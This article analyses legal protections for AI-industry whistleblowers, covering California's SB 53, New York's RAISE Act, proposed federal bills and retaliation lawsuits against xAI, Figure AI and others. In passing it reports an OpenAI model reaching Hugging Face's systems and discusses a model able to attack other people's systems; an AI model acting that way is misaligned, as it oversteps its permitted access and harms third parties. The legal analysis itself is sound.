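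Contractors who do red-teaming face a different problem because both levels of protection cover only employees. The Institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee, and Ganz and Koch also think a good lawyer could get some contractors covered by the Act. A freelancer who tests a model for three weeks would have little chance. Section 1107.1 doesn't protect the staff of an outside testing firm, because it restricts only frontier developers. Section 1102.5 may still bar their own firm from punishing them for reporting that a developer violated SB 53.

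The Act also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Luskin compares this to nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still harmed people's health. An employee worried about a lawful military use of her company's model would have to look for protection elsewhere.

### How legislators narrowed the bill

According to the Public Press, earlier drafts of SB 53 allowed any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer to qualify as a whistleblower. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators limited protection to employees in safety roles. Ganz and Koch add that protections for outside evaluation organisations were removed at the last minute, so those organisations are still bound by any confidentiality agreements they signed.

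Amendments listed by the Assembly committee removed contractors from the bill and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. Another late amendment added the exception for false statements made in good faith, which the evaluator's company could invoke by arguing that it had honestly misunderstood her results.

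Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Senator Scott Wiener's team about the harm from insiders revealing proprietary information. Gandhi defended the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. That concern explains limits on what employees may disclose, and to whom, better than it explains the removal of contractors, because a confidential report to the attorney general exposes the same secrets whether a contractor or an employee makes it. Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that the talks had also involved the governor's office, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details.

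The Act protects employees who report a violation of it before anyone has been harmed. It also protects those who warn of a catastrophic risk, even if their prediction proves wrong. The Public Press was right that the bill shrank, but it wrongly reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the Act protects warnings only after someone has died or been injured. The requirement of death or injury appears in the definition of critical safety incidents, which determines who is a covered employee and what the company must report.

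Wiener has called SB 53 the first law he knows of to protect whistleblowers who report unsafe practices that may be legal. New York had protected such reports since January 2022, without requiring a minimum number of casualties. The Institute calls SB 53 a "partial success", which seems fair. Ganz and Koch are more enthusiastic about the new rights, but they object that the Act leaves too much to employees. A developer that discovers a new danger in a released model does not have to tell the state until it causes harm, so officials may never find out if the evaluator says nothing.

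### What a worker can recover

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties over violations of the publication and incident-reporting duties. If the employee shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report.

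She can also ask for a temporary court order, for example to keep her job while the case continues. The Act directs courts to grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and to consider whether other covered employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. The order stays in force if the company appeals. Such an order could be valuable to an employee whose visa or unvested equity depends on her job, because winning damages two years later would not restore either.

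Luskin argues that the statute's lack of provisions on back pay and on compensatory and punitive damages will lead to more litigation, while the Institute writes that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages. Luskin is right about the wording, since section 1107.1, in the version published by FindLaw, expressly offers only attorney's fees and court orders. But the section also refers to a "civil action" by a "plaintiff" and adds its remedies to those under "all other laws of this state", which mostly supports the Institute's conclusion.

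An employee who reported a violation can therefore use section 1102.5's remedies too. If she reported only a danger, she would have to persuade a court that the new section implies a right to damages, or sue for dismissal in violation of public policy. The second claim looks strong because SB 53 supplies the statutory policy it needs. Luskin doubts whether the Act preserves such judge-made claims, but another provision states that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A demoted employee has a less certain claim to money because the public-policy exception generally covers only dismissal.

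The public penalties for retaliation are small. The Institute puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue that makes a developer "large". The $1 million cap applies when a large developer makes a prohibited false statement, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, but not when it retaliates. A company could face a penalty a hundred times larger for misdescribing the evaluator's tests than for firing her after she reported it. Her lawsuit and the resulting publicity would probably deter the company more than the fine.

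### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has no whistleblower provision in any of the ten sections of the amended text published by the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

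The original version of New York's RAISE Act protected employees and contractors who reported AI safety risks. Legislators removed this protection before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The office of Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, believed that New York's labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

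Bores's office was largely right. Section 740 already covers freelancers as well as employees, and the evaluator would not have to show a risk to more than 50 people or explain how closely a human supervised the attack. But she would usually have to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, which SB 53 does not require. New York also has no equivalent of SB 53's anonymous internal channel.

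The RAISE Act will still help employees indirectly, because section 740 protects reports of unlawful conduct, which will include violations of the Act. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, so an employee could report a missed deadline much sooner. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

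In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's secure portal. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report, says that workers can submit complaints anonymously and that James did not name any company or investigation. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, her office cited the RAISE Act, a state data-security law called the SHIELD Act, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its general civil powers.

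In her appeal, James asks for reports of unsafe practices as well as illegal ones, but her office's power to act still depends mainly on finding a violation. The appeal doesn't change who is protected, or the rule that an evaluator in New York must usually tell a supervisor first. A covered employee in California would take a risk by using the portal to report a danger that breaks no law, because SB 53 protects such reports only if they go to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone suitable inside the company.

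*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), lists Illinois and New York as states where SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks. It is unclear whether the Illinois framework has its own whistleblower provision. Either way, an evaluator there can try the state's general whistleblower statute, which sets no casualty threshold.

### Which companies qualify, and has anyone used the law?

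On 26 January 2026 the Institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is out of date. xAI is almost certainly a large developer now that SpaceX owns it, because the Act counts the revenue of affiliates. Anthropic and Google almost certainly qualify as well. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders usually have to infer whether a company meets that part of the test. From 2027, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, New York must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which should make them easier to identify.

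No whistleblower report or retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 appears to be public yet. In the closest case, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* dates his dismissal to September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to the company's leaders. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) instead relies on section 1102.5, another section of the Labor Code, the public-policy exception and two other claims under state law.

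The Act keeps employees' reports confidential, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how many employees have used it. The attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about these reports every year. The state's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027.

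## What would the bills before Congress change?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the evaluator in any state if she reported a danger that broke no law. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version. Other proposals would add similar protections, and some would also override state laws that AI workers now rely on. Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026.

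### What a worker could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, as posted on Senator Grassley's website, would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". As in most whistleblower laws, they would need only a reasonable belief that they are reporting one.

An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire "emerging" AI technology, meaning roughly anything at or beyond the state of the art. An engineer who found that her company stored its model weights carelessly could report it without naming a broken law or showing any danger to the public. The term doesn't cover the evaluator's discovery that her model can attack other people's systems, because nobody is stealing the model. It probably wouldn't cover the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 either, since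 no person acquired that model.

An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI. The company's false account of the tests might qualify as securities fraud or a deceptive trade practice. A breach of SB 53 would not qualify, because it is a state law. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws too, since states have legislated much faster than Congress.

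The other kind of AI violation is a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI seriously and specifically endangers national security or the public's health or safety. This would help the evaluator most, because she would not need to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as she would under SB 53. For decades, federal law has protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe.

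The words "failure to appropriately respond" are new, and Gitau and colleagues want to delete them. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. The evaluator's company would point to the safeguards it added before the release. Their argument somewhat overstates her burden, since she would need only a reasonable belief on each point. Colleagues who thought anyone could get around the safeguards would help her show that her belief was reasonable.

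The wording is a bigger problem for early warnings. Suppose the evaluator tells her manager about the attack on the day she discovers it, and the company dismisses her the next morning. Its lawyers could argue that she had not reported a failure to respond, because the company had not yet had time to respond to the danger. A court might reject that argument as absurd, but deleting the phrase would rule it out.

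### Who could report, and to whom

The bill's original definition of a "covered individual" includes current and former independent contractors, so a freelance red-teamer paid by the developer would have the same protection as its staff. Accounts of the bill differ on this point. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, mentions only "current and former AI employees", and Sayidali and colleagues say a later version extended protection to contractors.

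The bill sets no minimum revenue or computing power for employers, so it would apply to a ten-person start-up, or to a bank or hospital whose staff see it using AI dangerously. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

An employee of an outside testing firm would be only partly protected. Her own firm could not punish her for reporting a developer's violation, because the bill doesn't require the violation to be her employer's. But the developer could cut off her access to its models, because it doesn't pay her and so is not her employer. A report she made directly to the developer's staff would also be unprotected, because the bill covers internal reports only to her supervisor and to other people at her own firm who can investigate or act.

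Outside the company, a worker could report to a regulatory official, the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She would not have to tell her employer first, though New York usually requires this. Gitau and colleagues want to add state regulators and attorneys general to the list. The wording may already include them, because it refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying a federal one. A government body that only tests models and has no regulatory role might not count.

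### What she could recover

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the delay was not due to her bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case.

Under the bill, a dismissed employee would have 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, because the bill uses the complaint procedure in the aviation whistleblower statute. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year time limit, which applies only to the lawsuit she can bring after complaining to the department. If she relied on the six-year figure, she could lose her claim three months after her dismissal.

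If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. The bill provides for no reward for reporting and no fine for the company. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation. They also want courts to be able to protect a worker's job during the case. The aviation procedure partly does this, because the department can order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, even if the employer objects.

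No contract could waive or alter these rights. An employer could not force a whistleblower into arbitration before she sought relief. Arbitration is a private process that would keep the dispute out of court and usually out of public view.

### Three gaps in the proposals

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, but they think it and the competing proposals leave out three ways AI companies keep people quiet.

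The ban on waivers would help a worker whose company is already threatening her with her NDA, but not a colleague who reads the same NDA and decides to stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping NDAs deter people from speaking even when they are unenforceable. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses this by making it a violation merely to impose such an agreement.

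Gitau and colleagues would copy that SEC rule into the bill, but it would need an enforcer. The SEC can penalise a company even if it has silenced nobody. It did so in a record number of cases in its 2024 financial year, with one penalty of $18 million. Under the AI bill, the Labor Department would mostly hear from workers whose employers had already punished them. Even with the SEC's rule in place, companies keep writing these agreements, as Sayidali and colleagues admit.

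The proposals also leave out people no company pays. Academics and volunteer red-teamers test models through accounts that the developer can suspend, and some researchers who test without an invitation risk a lawsuit. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement, which would help invited testers but not researchers who work on their own initiative. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to end someone's access, so any wider protection would have to distinguish a genuine breach from a pretext.

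The last gap is that the bill doubles "back pay" without saying whether that includes equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity when he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and he kept it because the company backed down after press coverage. Gitau and colleagues note that a California court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages, although a ruling on state law would not bind a federal court interpreting this bill.

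If equity makes up half of an engineer's pay, doubling an award based on salary alone would give her about what she would have earned in full. It would not replace shares she had already earned and lost, which can be worth several years' salary. At a private company, she may also be able to sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so a former employee whom the company shut out of a sale would have an argument that this was illegal. Sayidali and colleagues would settle the question by adding one sentence that names equity clawbacks as retaliation.

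### Trade secrets and the press

Companies worry that a broad whistleblower law would expose their trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* acknowledges the tension but argues that the bill safeguards employers' legitimate interests while protecting more people, and more kinds of report, than SB 53. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, and only reports to the authorities or inside the company. Current law already gives immunity for some confidential disclosures of trade secrets to government, so the bill's protection for reports to government would add little risk.

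Reports to Congress carry more risk because a federal official who leaks a trade secret can face prosecution, while the Constitution protects members of Congress for what they say in debate. A company could reasonably ask that reports containing technical designs go to a committee with secure procedures, which would burden the evaluator very little.

None of the proposals appears to protect disclosure to the press, the public or an independent researcher. Gitau and colleagues would protect such disclosure when official channels have failed to act within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the worker reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They would exclude classified information. Ganz and Koch, two of Gitau's co-authors, elsewhere advised American legislators against attempting public-disclosure protection,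 so even the bill's supporters have not settled on whether to seek it.

### The other proposals

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered what Sayidali and colleagues call "nearly identical" protections as Senate amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so an amendment to it is much more likely to become law than a separate bill.

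On 4 June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues praise the draft for protecting both internal and external reports based on a reasonable belief, though they rank it below Grassley's bill. The draft is mainly meant to regulate the largest developers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes twice-yearly outside audits and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

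Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July. It is unclear which of the bills, if any, now contains the whistleblower clauses.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have a separate discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If those evaluators were federal employees, existing law would already protect most of them for reporting a substantial and specific danger, but federal law would give the company's own evaluators no such protection.

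| Proposal | Whistleblower protection | Effect on state law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Employees and contractors; includes dangers that break no law | No clause on it, so state protections would remain | Pending in both chambers |
| Defence-bill amendment 6115 | Nearly identical | Probably the same | Inclusion in the final defence bill uncertain |
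| Great American AI Act | Its own clauses, which Sayidali and colleagues consider weaker | Overrides state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, since split up |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Unclear whether it inherited the draft's clauses | As introduced, bars state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports; a revised version would spare stronger state laws | Introduced, under revision |
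| SAFE AI Act | None reported | Would not override stronger state laws | Discussion draft |

### What would happen to state protections

If Congress passed only the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, New York's section 740, California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 would still apply, and a worker could use whichever suited her case.

The Great American AI Act draft could remove some of that protection. Saxena writes that it would override state laws on how companies build AI models, while leaving general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws in place. General employment statutes such as section 740 don't regulate how anyone builds a model, so they would probably survive. SB 53's whistleblower section is less secure because it applies only to frontier developers, and Trahan's office has said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

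Even if Congress left every state ban on retaliation alone, it could remove the state safety duties whose violation workers can report. The evaluator's best argument in California is that a false summary of her tests breaches SB 53. If Congress cancelled the duty to publish a summary, she would have no such breach to report. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) made a similar case against federal override, listing the loss of safety standards first among the harms to AI whistleblowers.

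The FRONTIER Act would replace the state duties with federal ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under section 1102.5, a worker in California could then report a breach of the new federal duties. In a state without a similar law, a worker who reported a breach might have no protection unless Congress also passed a whistleblower provision.

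Trahan has since moved away from a full override. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her revised version would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### Why none of them has passed

Legal 500 reports that in late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote. Any senator can block such a request, as CBS News explains in *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, an article about a dispute over data centres. The attempt evidently failed, because the bill was still pending on 5 November.

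It is not clear who objected to Grassley's bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One was Senator John Kennedy's bill to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Senator Rand Paul stopped it because he thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The other may have been Grassley's. Senate leaders often ask every office about a bill before anyone raises it on the floor, so a senator can stop one without objecting in public.

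On 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill, with much of the attention on limits to chip exports to China. A filed amendment enters the bill only if the Senate adopts it or the negotiators add its text to the final version, and it was still uncertain whether the whistleblower protections would be included. Obernolte had hoped to combine his bills for a House vote in December. Kennedy was more pessimistic, saying in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that passing an AI bill would probably be impossible even in the weeks after the November elections.

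Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced under a new number. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster, and the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments from AI companies. In February 2026 it opposed a Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, and the bill died in the state senate.

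## How does a fired AI worker prove retaliation?

A dismissed worker usually has to prove that she made a protected report, that her employer knew or suspected it, that the employer then harmed her, and that the report contributed to the harm. Under California's section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley, the employer must then prove, to a higher standard than the worker had to meet, that it would have done the same thing without the report. But the best evidence of an employer's reasons is in its own files, and many claims end before a jury sees any of it.

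### The report and who knew about it

If the evaluator put her findings in writing, she can easily show what she reported and when. Her message should also cover what the statute protects, which in California means facts suggesting a violation of law. An email that only called the model dangerous would help her less than one that also said the published summary of her tests was false.

The worker must also show that the people behind her dismissal knew about the report or suspected her of making it. This is simple if she told the manager who dismissed her, but much harder if she reported anonymously, because the company can deny knowing who made the report. Section 1102.5 reduces this problem because it also protects workers suspected of reporting. If an executive who didn't know about the report dismissed her on the advice of a manager who did, courts can generally hold the company responsible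 for the manager's motive.

### Harm short of dismissal

Dismissal and demotion count as harm. For lesser measures, California courts ask whether the action materially affected the terms or conditions of the job. Taking the evaluator off all model testing would probably meet that standard, but a few unfriendly meetings would not.

Revealing a whistleblower's identity can also be retaliation. Anthony Menendez, an accountant at Halliburton, reported suspected accounting violations to the SEC and the company's audit committee. Halliburton then named him to his colleagues as the source of the SEC's inquiry, and they began to avoid him. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that this disclosure violated Sarbanes-Oxley and upheld an award of $30,000. The ruling could matter at AI companies, where a safety team may be so small that identifying a researcher as a whistleblower ends their working relationships.

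### What counts as a contributing factor

Employers rarely write down that they are firing someone for speaking up. In many American employment claims, the worker must first present evidence that suggests retaliation. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for the firing, and the worker must prove that this reason is a pretext. A worker with a mediocre performance record often fails at this last stage, even if her report also influenced the decision.

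The California Supreme Court rejected that framework for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through Lowe's stores. He alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours customers had not ordered, so that PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to an anonymous ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG later dismissed him, citing his failure to meet performance goals.

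A federal trial judge ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that its stated reason for firing him, poor sales, was a pretext. The federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court which test applied. It held unanimously that an employee needs to show only that his report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. Lawson could therefore win even if his sales really were poor.

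Sarbanes-Oxley divides the burden in the same way, using rules from the aviation whistleblower statute. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether a worker must also prove that the employer acted out of hostility. Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make his reports more favourable to their business. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, despite a recent strong performance review. A jury awarded him about $900,000.

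An appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that Murray had to prove that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that UBS bore him ill will. A manager who fires an evaluator because her reports are delaying a launch can't escape liability by showing that he liked her.

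In February 2025 a divided panel of the same appeals court overturned Murray's verdict again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision. The panel held that "tended to" was too loose, because jurors could have found for Murray if his report was the kind of thing that might lead to a dismissal, even if it had not led to his. It ordered a new trial, thirteen years after UBS had dismissed him. The ruling binds federal trial courts in New York but not in California, and other appeals courts have accepted similar wording.

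New York's section 740 has no contributing-factor rule, and courts there have generally used the older framework, in which the employee must show that the employer's stated reason for firing her was a pretext. An evaluator in New York can report a wider range of dangers than one in California, but may find it harder to prove that she was fired for reporting them.

### Would the company have fired her anyway?

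"Clear and convincing" means that a fact is highly probable, which is a stricter standard than "more likely than not". Courts don't attach percentages to these phrases, but suppose jurors thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed the evaluator even if she had reported nothing. They would have to find for her, because 60 per cent is not highly probable.

An employer with good records can still win without a trial. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, describes *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), in which an analyst lost her job after complaining that the county was giving her work below her grade. Her supervisor had written a memo listing acts of dishonesty and insubordination, which the analyst never meaningfully disputed. Her emails supported the memo, and in one she admitted to being "difficult" to work with. The appeals court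 applied the *Lawson* test and ruled for the county, because any reasonable jury would have found it highly probable that the county would have dismissed her even if she hadn't complained.

The case shows that the outcome can depend heavily on ordinary workplace messages. An evaluator who spends weeks arguing about a launch will probably write some angry ones. The company has a defence if it does dismiss people for that tone whatever the subject. But if the only evidence of insubordination is that she kept raising the danger, the company's reason for firing her is not independent of her report.

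Retaliation is harder to prove when the employer gives another reason for the dismissal, as OpenAI did in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned setting for sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies discriminating against him.

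If the law protected her objections, the timing might be enough to suggest that they contributed to her dismissal. But the company's reason, if true, would be a serious and unrelated ground for dismissal. To test it, a court would need to know when the colleague complained, who decided to investigate, what the investigators found, and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same thing. The company's case would be stronger if the complaint predated her objections, and weaker if the investigation began the day after them. Outsiders have none of this evidence, and a dismissed employee normally gets it only after she sues.

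Sayidali and colleagues conclude that "almost no one can prove" that the firing was retaliation. That may be too pessimistic about California law, which would put much of the burden of proof on OpenAI, but only after the fired employee showed that she had reported something she reasonably believed was a violation. An objection to a product on grounds of policy or taste would not qualify.

### Kim v. xAI and SpaceX

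More is known about Devin Kim's lawsuit because his lawyers, Sanford Heisler, have published the complaint. They allege that from December 2024 onwards Kim warned his supervisor (xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba) and others that the company was neglecting safety. In January 2025 he allegedly raised the risk that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would help users make bombs or biological weapons. He later studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and in August 2025 he sent a report on discrimination to the legal department. Ba allegedly received a copy.

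According to the complaint, Kim updated Elon Musk on the project on Friday 12 September and was due to demonstrate it to the company's leaders the following week. On the Monday, Ba allegedly told him the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim called Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who said during the meeting that there was no basis for the decision. Hendrycks allegedly called Kim that night to say that Ba had kept changing his explanation.

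If a jury believed this account, it would be easy to prove that xAI knew about Kim's concerns, and the timing of his firing would look suspicious. Shifting explanations are also classic evidence of a hidden motive. The jury would probably want to hear about them from Hendrycks, but xAI could question his neutrality because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety. CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Kim became president of that organisation shortly before he sued.

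The complaint also contains facts that xAI could use. Kim had been criticising the company's approach for nine months, and in July 2025 he moved to the safety team full-time. The company could argue that an employer that wanted to silence him would not have allowed the move. It could also argue that Ba simply thought the project was going badly.

The laws Kim cites may cause him more trouble. One is a federal ban on distributing information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction to someone the distributor knows intends to commit a violent crime. A chatbot that answers anyone who asks doesn't obviously fit that description. Another is a California provision stating that AI "should" not discriminate, which reads more like a statement of policy than a prohibition. His argument that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased looks stronger. He has to prove only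 that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI broke one of these laws, not that it did.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to CNA's request for comment, and their side of the case remains largely unknown. No ruling on the claims appears to be public.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that his allegations begin with his first week, when he says he found no formal safety procedures and no system for reporting incidents.

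In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard one of the robots could hit. He calculated that it produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He alleges that the next day a vice-president told him he was getting a $10,000 raise and praised his "positive mindset". Gruendel then wrote to the chief executive that the robot could permanently injure people, and told the chief engineer to keep staff away from the machines. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

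Figure dismissed him on 2 September. According to the lawsuit, the company cited a change in business direction at the time, but it later said he had performed poorly (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*). Both explanations could be true, since managers sometimes give a gentle reason in person and a blunter one once a lawsuit begins. But if Figure cites poor performance, it has to explain why it gave him a raise less than two months before dismissing him. Figure's spokesperson called the allegations "falsehoods" that the company would discredit in court.

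Gruendel also sues under section 98.6 of California's Labor Code. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, explains that this section creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint. Gruendel's warnings in July and August fall within that period, as does the August report by Kim, who also sues under section 98.6. The presumption mainly helps an employee get a case started, because the employer can rebut it with evidence of a legitimate reason.

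Gruendel has an advantage over most AI safety researchers because the people he said were in danger included his own colleagues, and employers already have legal duties to keep a workplace safe. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors, and that he warned this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". The evaluator's warning about cyberattacks on strangers would have support only from fraud law.

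It is unclear whether Figure has filed a counterclaim, and no ruling on the merits appears to be public.

### Deadlines and the Labor Department

A worker can lose a strong claim by filing it late. The deadlines differ so much that a lawyer will probably start by asking when the company dismissed her.

| Claim | Usual deadline | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal workplace safety law, section 11(c) | 30 days | Labor Department |
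| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | 180 days | Labor Department |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Two years | Court |
| California public-policy dismissal | Two years | Court |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Three years for lost pay, one year for the civil penalty | Court, or the state Labor Commissioner within one year |
| Dodd-Frank | Six years, or three from learning the key facts, with a limit of ten | Federal court |

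Kim sued almost nine months after his dismissal, well within California's time limits. The deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint would have passed by mid-March 2026, even if the Act had applied to xAI when it dismissed him.

Sarbanes-Oxley complaints go to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under more than twenty federal statutes. Investigators first check whether the worker has described a plausible claim, then get the employer's response and interview witnesses. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it can order immediate reinstatement.

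Either side then has 30 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Further appeals go to the department's review board and a federal appeals court. After 180 days without a final decision, the worker may go to federal court and ask for a jury, as Murray did. This waiting period is separate from the 180-day deadline for filing the complaint.

Few workers win at OSHA. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley and found that employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5 per cent before administrative judges. Those figures are two decades old, but OSHA still rules for the worker in only a small share of its cases. Many more end in settlements, which can include substantial payments. Most of OSHA's cases concern workplace safety, so its overall results are only a rough guide to how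 it would treat an engineer who reported that a company had misled investors about an AI model.

### Arbitration

Many American employment contracts require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Federal law generally makes these clauses enforceable, and in 2023 a federal appeals court blocked California's attempt to stop employers from requiring them. The arbitrator can award the same remedies as a court, but the worker usually gets fewer of the company's documents, appeals are very limited, and the ruling sets no precedent.

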